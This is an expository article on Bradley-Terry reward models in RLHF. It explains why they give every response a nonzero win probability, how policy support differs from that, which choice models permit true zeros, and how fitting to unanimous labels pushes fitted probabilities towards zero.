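# Whether learned reward models give every response a nonzero probability of being preferred

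## Reward models, policies and the meaning of support

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on records of which response people preferred, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI used RLHF for the first ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages that follow learning to predict text.

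The usual reward model turns scores into probabilities with a formula that always gives a response a nonzero chance of being preferred to a rival. This doesn't imply that people would ever choose that response, or that the trained language model can write it.

### One comparison, start to finish

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Here, a response is a complete summary of a post. In one post, a 20-year-old man who is about to cycle to the beach on his first ever date asks for tips. One machine-written summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another mentions that this is his first date, that he is cycling there and that he is nervous. Suppose a hired labeler reads both and picks the second.

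That choice becomes one row of data containing the post, the preferred summary and the rejected summary. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Their reward model began as a copy of a language model that could already write summaries, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training then adjusts the network so that the preferred summary in each row tends to score above the rejected one. The data include no target scores. One practical reason is that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings in early experiments reported by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

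The language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the responses to each prompt. During the last stage, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the kind of summary that scored well. People preferred the summaries of a small policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

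### From a score gap to a win probability

The Bradley-Terry model is the link between scores and choices. Take two responses to the same prompt and subtract the second score from the first. The result is the score gap, and

win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score gap)).

The win probability is the model's probability that a person prefers the first response to the second, so it is defined only for a pair of responses.

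Suppose the reward model gives the summary with the nervous cyclist a score of 3 and the other summary a score of 1. The gap is 2, so the model gives the first summary a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%, of being preferred. For the other summary, the gap is −2 and the same formula gives about 12%. Equal scores give 50% each. As long as the scores are finite, the probability is never exactly zero or one, because the exponential of a finite number is positive and finite.

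Training also uses this formula to measure the network's error. For each row of data, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the win probability that the network gave to the labeler's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the labeler picked the summary with the 88% win probability, and about 2.13 if the labeler picked the other one. In the second case, training would change the two scores much more.

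Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the win probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 13 and 11 have the same gap as scores of 3 and 1, so a score of −4 alone doesn't show whether a response is bad. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. If every score doubles, the gap of 2 becomes 4 and the win probability rises from 88% to 98%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free" because only differences count, but the win probabilities are unaffected only by shifts and are quite sensitive to scale.

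The formula was developed for rating competitors. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo about chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with a version of the formula for choosing among four texts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the two-response version for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

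### The training objective

If the score were all that counted, training would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

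E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y, and E is the average over responses drawn from the policy π. The reference policy is π_ref. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

again averaged over responses drawn from π. The strength β is a positive number that the developer chooses. In words, the objective is the expected score minus a KL penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer to where it began.

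Suppose the reference policy writes a certain summary 1% of the time and the new policy writes it 10% of the time. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that summary's score by about 0.23. A response that has become less likely gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the new policy's responses is never negative.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from putting all its probability on a few responses, and to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, since people judged the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. Papers differ in whether a larger β means a stronger or a weaker penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), for instance, write the weight on the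 penalty as 1/β in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

This objective does not include the win probability, which is used to train the reward model. After that, the policy receives only the reward model's scores.

### Support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. A fair die has the numbers one to six in its support, and replacing the six with a second five would remove six from the support. A policy's outcomes are responses, so its support at a given prompt is the set of responses it could produce. A policy has full support if that set contains every response.

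"Every response" has to be defined, for example by a vocabulary and a maximum length. In one of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had a policy continue a passage by 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows roughly 10^113 different continuations, nearly all of them gibberish. Full support means that every continuation has a probability above zero, but it sets no lower limit on that probability. Because the probabilities must sum to one across so many continuations, nearly all of the continuations are too unlikely for anyone ever to see.

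For each pair of responses to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives one probability that the first wins and another that the second wins, and these two sum to one. A policy's probabilities instead sum to one over all possible responses to the prompt. The phrase "every response has a positive probability" can therefore refer to either win probability or policy probability.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

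- The reward model gives each response a win probability above zero against any rival.
- People would in fact sometimes prefer each response to any rival.
- The trained policy gives each response a probability above zero.

The Bradley-Terry formula with finite scores gives every response a nonzero probability of being preferred to any other, regardless of what the responses are or what people think of them.

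The second question is about people and cannot be settled by arithmetic. Halpern and colleagues use separate notation for the two. They define the real preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other, which can be anything from zero to one inclusive. The function that turns a score gap into a probability never outputs exactly zero or one. People often disagree. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues report nearly the same figure for their labelers. But those figures are averages over many pairs of reasonable responses, so they don't show whether anybody would ever choose a particular terrible one.

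The second claim also depends on what counts as preferring. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the comparison is lopsided. If such mistakes count as preferences, the claim becomes much easier to satisfy but also much less interesting.

The third claim depends on how the policy computes its probabilities and how it is run. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the standard argument in *The Invisible Leash*. A language model uses the softmax function to turn its raw outputs into token probabilities. If those outputs are finite and no token is blocked, every finite response that the generation rules permit has positive probability. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the reward model. The paper adds that many correct responses are still so improbable that sampling will effectively never produce them.

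A small example shows that none of the three claims entails another. The prompt asks for the capital of France, and the only two possible responses are "Paris" and "Lyon". Everyone who compares them always picks "Paris". A Bradley-Terry reward model scores them 3 and −2, a gap of 5, which gives "Lyon" a win probability of about 0.7%. The policy always answers "Paris". Raheja and Pochhi note that the best policy without a KL penalty behaves this way, putting probability one on the top-scoring response and zero on the rest. An ordinary language model also behaves this way if its operator has it pick the most likely token at every step, as Stiennon and colleagues did for their final human evaluations. In this example, the first claim is true and the other two are false.

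Suppose a prompt asks for a name for a grey cat, and 60 people in 100 prefer "Smoky" to "Ash" while the other 40 prefer "Ash". The developer replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with a cruder rule under which the higher score always wins. Ziegler and colleagues used a rule like this in place of human labelers in one of their experiments. "Smoky" has the higher score, so the rule gives "Ash" a win probability of zero. That probability is wrong, because 40 people in 100 prefer "Ash", but a policy that always picks the top-scoring name will indeed never suggest it.

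The third claim can be true on its own. In the France example with the crude rule, "Lyon" has a win probability of zero and nobody prefers it. But if the policy is an ordinary language model that samples from its full vocabulary, it still gives that answer after training, perhaps once in ten thousand times.

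## Why the Bradley-Terry formula never gives zero, and which preference models do

The last step in a reward model is a weighted sum of finitely many finite numbers, so in exact arithmetic every score is finite, and so is the difference d between any two scores. The Bradley-Terry win probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Since exp(−d) is positive and finite, the denominator is finite and greater than one, and the probability is strictly between zero and one.

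To give a win probability of p, the network has to produce a gap of log(p / (1 − p)), called the log-odds. A win probability of 1% takes a gap of about −4.6, and one in a million takes about −13.8. A probability of zero would take a gap of minus infinity, so if nobody would ever choose a response over some rival, a Bradley-Terry model can come close to zero but can't represent it exactly.

### Noise without a limit

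The formula assumes that a person's impression of an option varies from one occasion to the next, an idea the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The economist Daniel McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) sets out the usual version of Thurstone's model, in which the impression is a fixed score plus random noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the person picks whichever option makes the better impression. The win probability is then Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ measures the noise. The Bradley-Terry formula follows from the same assumptions with noise of a slightly different shape.

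Thurstone's model never gives zero either, because normal noise has no upper limit and can overturn any finite gap. But its probabilities fall much faster at large gaps. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that trails by ten points wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a normal model with the same overall amount of noise, it wins less than once in 50 million.

If the noise has a limit, a response that trails by enough has exactly zero probability of being preferred. For example, if an impression can differ from the score by at most one point in either direction, a response that trails by more than two points never wins. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, use limited noise in this way to construct a model with zero choice probabilities. Positivity, choice theorists' term for the assumption that every choice probability is above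 zero, thus depends on how badly people can misjudge in the rarest cases, which are the hardest to observe.

The proof extends to any function g that turns a gap into a win probability and is strictly increasing over the whole real line. For any gap d, g(d) is greater than g(d − 1), which is at least zero, and less than g(d + 1), which is at most one, so g(d) lies strictly between zero and one. The curve would have to go flat somewhere to reach zero. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, assume a strictly increasing curve when they analyse pairwise models. Their definition of a preference model also excludes zero and one as outputs.

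### Choosing among several responses

For choices among more than two responses, researchers use the Plackett-Luce model. The probability that response a comes out best in a set is

exp(score of a) / (sum of exp(score) over every response in the set).

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With three responses that score 3, 1 and −1, their probabilities of being ranked first are 87%, 12% and 1.6%. The probability of a complete ranking is the probability that its top response is ranked first, times the probability that its second response is ranked first among those left, and so on. Every ranking has a nonzero probability, because a product of positive numbers is positive. In this example, the exact reverse of the expected order has a probability of about 0.2%.

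The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula for the best response in a 1959 book, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate the result. Luce assumed, rather than derived, positivity for every pair of options. He also assumed a rule now called the choice axiom. Under this rule, the chance of choosing an option from a large set equals the chance that the choice falls within a smaller set containing it, times the chance of choosing it when only the smaller set is on offer. The odds between two options therefore stay the same whatever else is available. Choice probabilities satisfy both assumptions if and only if some set of finite scores produces them through the formula above.

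Given the choice axiom, positivity for pairs is enough to guarantee it for every finite set. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) has a short proof. Suppose that people never choose option a from a set A, although a sometimes beats each member of A in a pair. For any other member b, the choice axiom gives

P(a from A) = P(a over b) × [ P(a from A) + P(b from A) ].

The left side is zero and P(a over b) is not, so the bracket must be zero, which means P(b from A) is also zero. The same argument works for every b, so every option in A would have probability zero. This is impossible because the probabilities sum to one.

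Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider this full-support condition too restrictive because it can imply that people sometimes choose options plainly worse than other available ones. Raheja and Pochhi also list the Bradley-Terry formula as an assumption that people's real preferences can violate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula as a special case of a broader model that gives each response a probability distribution over quality levels instead of a single score.

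### How far above zero?

"Every win probability is above zero" is a weaker statement than "no win probability is below 0.000045". The second sets a uniform floor, which is a single positive lower bound for every pair.

If every score lies between −5 and 5, the largest possible gap is 10, so no win probability can fall below 1 / (1 + exp(10)), which is about 0.000045. We can calculate this bound from the range of the scores without looking at any responses.

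Now suppose scores have no limit. A response scores 0, and its rivals score 10, 20, 30 and so on without end. Its probabilities of beating the first three are about 45 in a million, 2 in a billion and 9 in 100 trillion. Every probability in the sequence is above zero, but the sequence eventually falls below any positive number.

If the network is fixed and the set of responses is finite, one of the win probabilities must be the smallest, so there is a positive floor. The formula alone doesn't determine how low that floor is. A score gap of 50 gives the lower-scored response a win probability of about 2 × 10^−22. The usual training objective puts no fixed limit on the scores, and with some datasets it drives them towards infinity. Arguing that a response would win at least once in a million comparisons therefore requires evidence about the range of scores, in addition to the formula.

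### Preferred to what?

The probability that a response is preferred also depends on which responses it is compared with. For example, a response might score −2 when, of the ten other responses to the same prompt, nine score 3 and one scores −2.

Against a named rival that scores 3, its win probability is about 0.7%. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry reading.

Against a rival drawn at random from the other ten, the response wins about 5.6% of the time. Nearly all of those wins come from the one draw in ten that pairs it with the other weak response, which it beats half the time. The figure would change if the rivals came from somewhere else, such as a better policy. Such an average can be above zero even if the response has no chance against some of the rivals.

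Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that people would pick the response as the best of all eleven is about 0.07%. This probability falls as more responses are added. For N responses with scores between −5 and 5, the lowest possible probability is 1 / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(10)). For the roughly 10^113 continuations in the text-continuation task of Ziegler and colleagues, that is about 5 × 10^−118.

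If responses can be of any length, there are infinitely many of them. If their scores are all at least some number m, the Plackett-Luce formula can't define the probability that a response is the best of all, because every term in its denominator is at least exp(m) and the sum is infinite. Setting a length limit and raising it step by step doesn't help, since the probability of each response falls towards zero as the limit rises.

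The sum can converge only if longer texts score much worse. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,257. If scores fell by a constant amount per token, that amount would have to exceed log(50,257), about 10.8. A text of 100 tokens would then score over 1,000 points below an empty one. Limiting the length of texts is simpler. Luce's theorem covers only finite sets anyway, and Xu and Kankanhalli also assume a finite number of options.

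The other two readings don't need a length limit. A comparison with one rival involves only two scores, and an average of positive win probabilities over randomly drawn rivals is positive even if there are infinitely many possible rivals.

### Pairs that nobody compared

Because win probabilities depend only on score gaps, the model also makes predictions about pairs that were never compared. If A scores 4.6 points above B, and B scores 4.6 points above C, then A scores 9.2 points above C. Adding score gaps multiplies the odds. A 4.6-point gap gives a win probability of about 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, so the model's odds for A over C are about 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1.

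Checking that prediction would take many thousands of comparisons of the same two responses, because it implies only about one upset in 9,800. The number also depends heavily on the choice of curve. In Thurstone's model, each 99% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.33 standard deviations. The two gaps add up to about 4.65, which gives odds of roughly 600,000 to 1. The two models give the same probabilities for both pairs that people compared, but their odds for the pair that people did not compare differ by a factor of about 60.

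Xu and Kankanhalli study how this arithmetic can also turn small errors about lopsided pairs into large errors elsewhere. In their example, A beats C in 99% of comparisons, C beats B in 2%, and the data contain no comparison of A with B. Through chance or different settings, one reward model trained on these data gives A a 99.99% probability of beating C, and another gives 98.01%. Both give C a 2% probability of beating B, so the odds are 49 to 1 that B beats C.

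The odds for A over B are the odds for A over C divided by 49. The model with 98.01% has odds of about 49 to 1 for A over C, so it gives A a 0.50 probability of beating B. The model with 99.99% has odds of 9,999 to 1 for A over C, and therefore about 204 to 1 for A over B. Xu and Kankanhalli report this as a win probability of about 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995, which makes their point slightly stronger. The gap between the two models grows from about two percentage points on A against C to about fifty on A against B.

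This happens because the logistic curve is nearly flat close to one. A win probability of 98.01% needs a gap of 3.9, whereas 99.99% needs a gap of 9.2. The extra 5.3 points barely change the win probability when A is compared with C, but they matter much more when A is compared with B because they fall on the steep middle of the curve. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any pairwise model with a smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing curve that approaches zero and one has the same weakness. For any multiple, however large, there are win probabilities near zero or one at which a small change moves another win probability by more than that multiple of the change.

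Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, and no examples compared the first with the third. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, then asked each trained model for its preference 200 times. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the stated preference from near zero to near one. Not all the jumps came where the theory predicted, and they suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may be responsible. The result is suggestive, but a language model stating preferences among animals differs considerably from the two-number calculation in the proof.

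They conclude that developers must trade off representing near-unanimous preferences against keeping the model stable. In their analysis, asking people to rank three or more responses reduces the problem, but each judgement costs more.

### Models with true zeros

One way to get zeros is to change the shape of the curve. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2013) describes a person who sets their own choice probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends on those probabilities. If the penalty for giving an option probability p is p log p, the result is the logistic formula. The slope of this penalty is minus infinity at p = 0, so raising an option's probability slightly above zero always leaves the person better off. Some economists have instead used a penalty of p², whose slope at zero is zero. With two options, an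 option's win probability then follows the straight line 1/2 + d/4, where d is its utility minus the other option's. The probability reaches zero at d = −2 and stays at zero for lower values of d.

Another approach keeps the logistic formula when the options are close in value, but gives an option zero probability when a much better one is available. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. Alice occasionally chooses beer over wine, or soda over beer, but never chooses soda when wine is available.

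No finite scores fit these choices, because the gaps in the first two pairs are finite and their sum, the gap between wine and soda, must be finite too. Luce's model can produce a zero only by giving soda a utility of zero (a score of minus infinity), but then Alice would never choose soda over beer either.

*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes a general test that detects this. Take three options, such as wine, beer and soda. Under Luce's model, the probabilities of choosing wine over beer, beer over soda and soda over wine must have the same product as the probabilities of the reverse choices, which are beer over wine, soda over beer and wine over soda. In Alice's case the first product is zero and the second is not.

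Echenique and Saito's solution lets one option dominate another. In the version closest to a reward model, an option drops out if another option's utility is more than 1 + α times its own, and the ordinary formula divides the probability among the options that remain. Utility is the exponential of the score, so an option drops out when its score is more than log(1 + α) below another's. Suppose wine, beer and soda have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and this threshold is 3. Wine beats beer 88% of the time, as before, and beer beats soda 88% of the time. But the scores of wine and soda differ by 4, so wine beats soda every time, compared with 98% of the time in the Bradley-Terry model.

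Luce provided separately for such cases in the 1959 book. Horan (2018) points out in *Threshold Luce Rules* that the original choice axiom has two parts. The familiar multiplication rule applies only if each option in the set has some chance against each of the others. If an option never beats some rival in the set, which Luce called perfect discrimination, the other part lets us delete that option without changing the probabilities of the rest. One of the book's theorems derives the usual formula only for sets with no perfect discrimination between any pair.

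Early critics found this treatment of zeros artificial. Horan defends it and shows that the full axiom, combined with a condition on chains of preferences from the same book, exactly describes a person who first discards the clearly inferior options and then chooses among the rest by Luce's formula. Horan also finds positivity implausible because, under the standard model, people sometimes choose an option even if it is vastly worse than all the others.

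Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop only positivity and keep the multiplication rule for every set. The resulting model describes a person who always picks from the options with the highest utility and uses Luce's formula to break ties. They show that this is the limit of the ordinary noisy model as the noise disappears. With a utility gap of 2, the weaker option wins 12% of the time at the normal noise level, about 2 times in a billion at a tenth of that level, and never with no noise. Alice doesn't fit this model either. If wine ties with beer and beer ties with soda, wine has to tie with soda, so the model implies that Alice would sometimes choose soda over wine.

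A zero probability in these models need not mean that an option is bad. Echenique and Saito note that the person may not have paid attention to it. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, use models of this family to separate limited attention from a poor ability to tell options apart. The difference matters when a labeler reads two long responses, because somebody who skims may pass over a good response every time without having judged it.

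### A number for every pair

The most general option replaces scores with a table that gives each pair of responses its own win probability, anywhere from zero to one inclusive. The only requirement is that the two responses' probabilities of beating each other sum to one. A table for 1,000 responses has 499,500 entries, compared with 1,000 scores in a Bradley-Terry model. It can record Alice's preferences exactly, but it doesn't provide a probability for a pair that nobody compared, which is the main reason for using scores.

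A table can also hold cycles, in which people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi say that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that scores rule out cycles, because A can't score above B, B above C and C above A. The paper discusses a compromise called the General Preference Model, in which a network turns each response separately into a list of numbers and a formula combines the two lists into one number for the pair. Swapping the responses reverses that number's sign. Cycles are possible because the number for A against C need not equal the sum of the numbers for A against B and B against C.

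But allowing cycles doesn't by itself allow zeros. If a logistic function turns the pair's number into a win probability, the proof at the start of this section applies unchanged. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that language models often make cyclic choices when asked to judge, and explain the cycles as a blend of several consistent orderings. They fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models plus a noise component. Mixing breaks the rule that log-odds add, but the mixture still never gives zero, because an average of positive win probabilities is positive.

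People's preferences can depart from the Bradley-Terry model in two separate ways, through cycles or through zero probabilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes the pairwise preference probabilities behind a dataset from the Bradley-Terry model fitted to it. Statisticians have shown that fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the formula. But if any of the true preference probabilities is zero, no finite scores can match it.

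### Allowing for mistakes

The 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed moves predictions in the opposite direction, away from zero. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the predicted probability of choosing the first clip becomes

0.05 + 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry win probability).

This probability stays between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are. The range follows from the assumption, which gives every pair the same 5% floor without limiting the scores.

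Under the plain formula, a person comparing a robot that walks with one that lies on its back should almost never choose the wrong one. But contractors in these experiments averaged three to five seconds per query, and a tired contractor working at that speed will sometimes make this mistake.

The change also limits how much a single labeling mistake can affect training. With the plain formula, the penalty for a row is about 10 if the labeler picks a clip that scores ten points lower than the other, and it grows without limit as the gap widens. With the 5% floor, the penalty never exceeds −log(0.05), or about 3. In a model with true zeros, one mistaken click on an option given zero probability produces an infinite penalty, which makes such a model awkward to train on comparisons from hurried human labelers.

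The 5% is a prediction about which button the person will press. It would be the same even if nobody had ever sincerely preferred the robot lying on its back. The assumption also does not solve Xu and Kankanhalli's problem, because a tiny change in a prediction just below 95% again corresponds to a large change in the score gap.

### Zero or merely small?

Most models exclude truly one-sided preferences, even though people may well have them. McFadden gave the standard reason in a paper (variously dated 1973 and 1974). As Fudenberg and colleagues report it, nobody can distinguish a probability of zero from a small positive one using data.

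Suppose 3,000 people compare two responses and none of them picks the second. At 95% confidence, this rules out a true win probability above about 0.1% for the second response, but it doesn't rule out smaller probabilities or zero. No finite dataset can therefore disprove the assumption that every win probability is above zero, and making that assumption gives modellers a formula that is easier to work with.

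Alós-Ferrer and Mihm approach the same fact through real datasets, where zeros are common because an experimenter can't ensure that somebody picks every option. They want a theory that works with the observed frequencies as they are. The two positions are compatible because an observed frequency of zero describes a sample, whereas positivity is an assumption about what would happen in an unlimited number of further choices.

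McFadden's argument justifies assuming positive probabilities because it is convenient, and gives no evidence that the small probabilities are real. One sincere choice of the second response would show that its probability is above zero, but no number of rejections could show that the probability is exactly zero.

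## How fitting to finite data drives probabilities towards zero

Suppose 100 labelers compare two responses, A and B, and 80 of them pick A. The average training penalty is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by log(80/20), about 1.39. At that gap, the model gives B a 20% win probability, which matches the share of labelers who picked B.

Now suppose all 100 pick A. The penalty for each row is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. It is about 0.0067 at a gap of 5, 0.000045 at a gap of 10 and 2 in a billion at a gap of 20. Its slope is −1 / (1 + exp(gap)), which is always negative, so a larger gap always fits better and no finite gap is best. Statisticians say the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the scores that make the observed choices most probable, doesn't exist or lies at infinity, where B's win probability is zero.

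This can happen even if many people prefer B, because the fit depends only on the labels that the developer happened to collect.

### Ford's condition

With three or more responses, the best-fitting scores can be finite even if one response wins every comparison with another. L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if every way of splitting the responses into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. These scores are unique once we fix the zero point.

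The two small datasets below differ in a single label. The percentages are the fitted win probabilities of the first response in each pair.

| Pair | Wins, dataset 1 | Fit, dataset 1 | Wins, dataset 2 | Fit, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–1 | 77% | 3–1 | 75% |
| B against C | 3–1 | 77% | 4–0 | 100% in the limit |
| A against C | 1–0 | 92% | 1–0 | 100% in the limit |

Dataset 1 meets the condition. C never beat A, but C beat B once and B beat A once, and this limits how far A's score can rise above C's. The fit gives C an 8% chance of beating A.

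In dataset 2, C's only win has become a loss, so A or B wins every comparison with C. Raising the scores of A and B by one point each widens both gaps to C and lowers the penalty, while leaving the gap between A and B unchanged. We can repeat this indefinitely. The gap between A and B still settles at log 3, about 1.10, because each has beaten the other.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) turns the condition into a test for each pair of responses. In this test, an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of every comparison. If the arrows lead from one response to the other and back, the fitted win probability is strictly between zero and one. If they lead only one way, it is exactly one for the response where they start and zero for the other. If they lead neither way, any value from zero to one fits the data equally well.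 This last case includes two responses that each lost once to the same rival. Both scores fall without limit, and the data don't determine which falls further.

### One label per pair

Preference data for language models usually fails Ford's condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that developers typically compare each response with one other response, once. This gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, but linking them into one connected set takes at least N − 1. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes on their answers. It had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average.

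A pair with one label is always unanimous, and a pair with a few labels often is. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels all favour A about 51% of the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In about half of such pairs, the best fit therefore gives B a win probability of zero, although one person in five prefers it. Ten labels all favour A about 11% of the time. If 99% of people prefer A, it takes about 300 labels to have a 95% chance that at least one favours B.

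If one labeler strictly ranks several responses, the top response still gets an infinite fitted score because it has no losses. The developer needs conflicting labels to get finite scores.

Enough repeated labels will eventually supply that disagreement. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves a lower bound on the chance of a finite fit. Suppose the comparisons connect n responses and each compared pair has L labels. The chance is at least

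1 − n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))^L,

where κ is the odds that the strongest response beats the weakest. With 1,000 responses and odds of 99 to 1, the bound reaches 95% at about 1,700 labels per pair. This is a cautious figure, because the proof requires each response in every compared pair to win at least once, which is more than Ford's condition demands.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives a sharper result by weighting each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the true win probability. A finite fit is very likely if the weighted comparisons connect the items well enough. An even match has a weight of 0.25 and a 99-to-1 match has a weight of about 0.01, so about 25 of the lopsided comparisons count as much as one even comparison. The smallest win probabilities therefore need the most comparisons to estimate.

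### How fast the gap grows

Training takes a finite number of steps, so it never reaches an infinite score. Suppose the gap between A's and B's scores is the only parameter and starts at zero, and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is one. If every label favours A, each step adds 1 / (1 + exp(gap)) to the gap. This is B's current win probability, so the steps shrink as B becomes less likely to win.

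After t steps, to a close approximation,

gap + exp(gap) = t + 1.

The exponential soon dominates the left side, so the gap grows like log t. After 100 steps, the gap is about 4.6 and B's win probability is about 1%. After 10,000 steps, the gap is about 9.2 and the probability about 0.01%, and after a million steps, they are about 13.8 and one in a million. In this example, B's probability is roughly one divided by the number of steps, so it reflects how long training ran. The same growth can affect a policy trained directly on preferences, where it changes the probabilities of the responses themselves.

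*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for linear models with many parameters. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, then after t steps of gradient descent the weights have grown like log t and the average penalty has fallen like 1/t. A reward model is linear in this sense if training changes only its final layer, because its score is then a weighted sum of fixed features.

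The reward gap grows faster for some pairs than for others. For the pairs that are hardest to separate, it grows like log t after t steps, so the loser's probability falls like 1/t. For a pair that the learned weights separate three times as widely, the gap grows like 3 log t and the loser's probability falls like 1/t³. After 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, the loser's probability is one in a thousand for the hardest pairs and one in a billion for the easier one. Both probabilities could come from a single label per pair. The theorem covers plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and Soudry and colleagues warn that optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, can converge to a different direction.

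In practice, reward model training is short. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains on 70,000 pairs twice in batches of 256, for about 550 updates. Each pair contributes directly to only two of them. We can't put 550 into the one-parameter formula, because the learning rate is far smaller than one and every update also changes the scores of other responses. But stopping early limits the score gaps here too, and the developer chooses when to stop.

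### Penalties, smoothing and priors

Another remedy is to charge for large gaps. Suppose we add (0.01/2) × gap² to the penalty for our unanimous pair. The extra term pulls the gap back with a force of 0.01 × gap, while the label pushes it forward with a force equal to B's win probability. The two balance when

1 / (1 + exp(gap)) = 0.01 × gap.

The solution is a gap of about 3.36, which gives B a win probability of 3.4%. If the squared penalty is ten times weaker, the gap rises to about 5.2 and B's win probability falls to 0.5%.

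Label smoothing changes the labels instead. With smoothing at 10%, training counts each choice as 90% of a vote for the winner and 10% of a vote for the loser. The penalty becomes

0.9 × log(1 + exp(−gap)) + 0.1 × log(1 + exp(gap)).

This is lowest at a gap of log 9, about 2.20, where B's win probability is 10%.

If ten labels all favour A instead of just one, and we add up their losses while keeping the original squared penalty, the gap grows from 3.36 to about 5.2. With smoothing, B's probability stays at 10% even if ten thousand labels all favour A.

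Smoothing also differs from the allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers. With that allowance, the predicted probability of A still rises towards its 95% limit as the gap grows. If every label favours A, a larger gap therefore still fits better, and the best-fitting score remains infinite.

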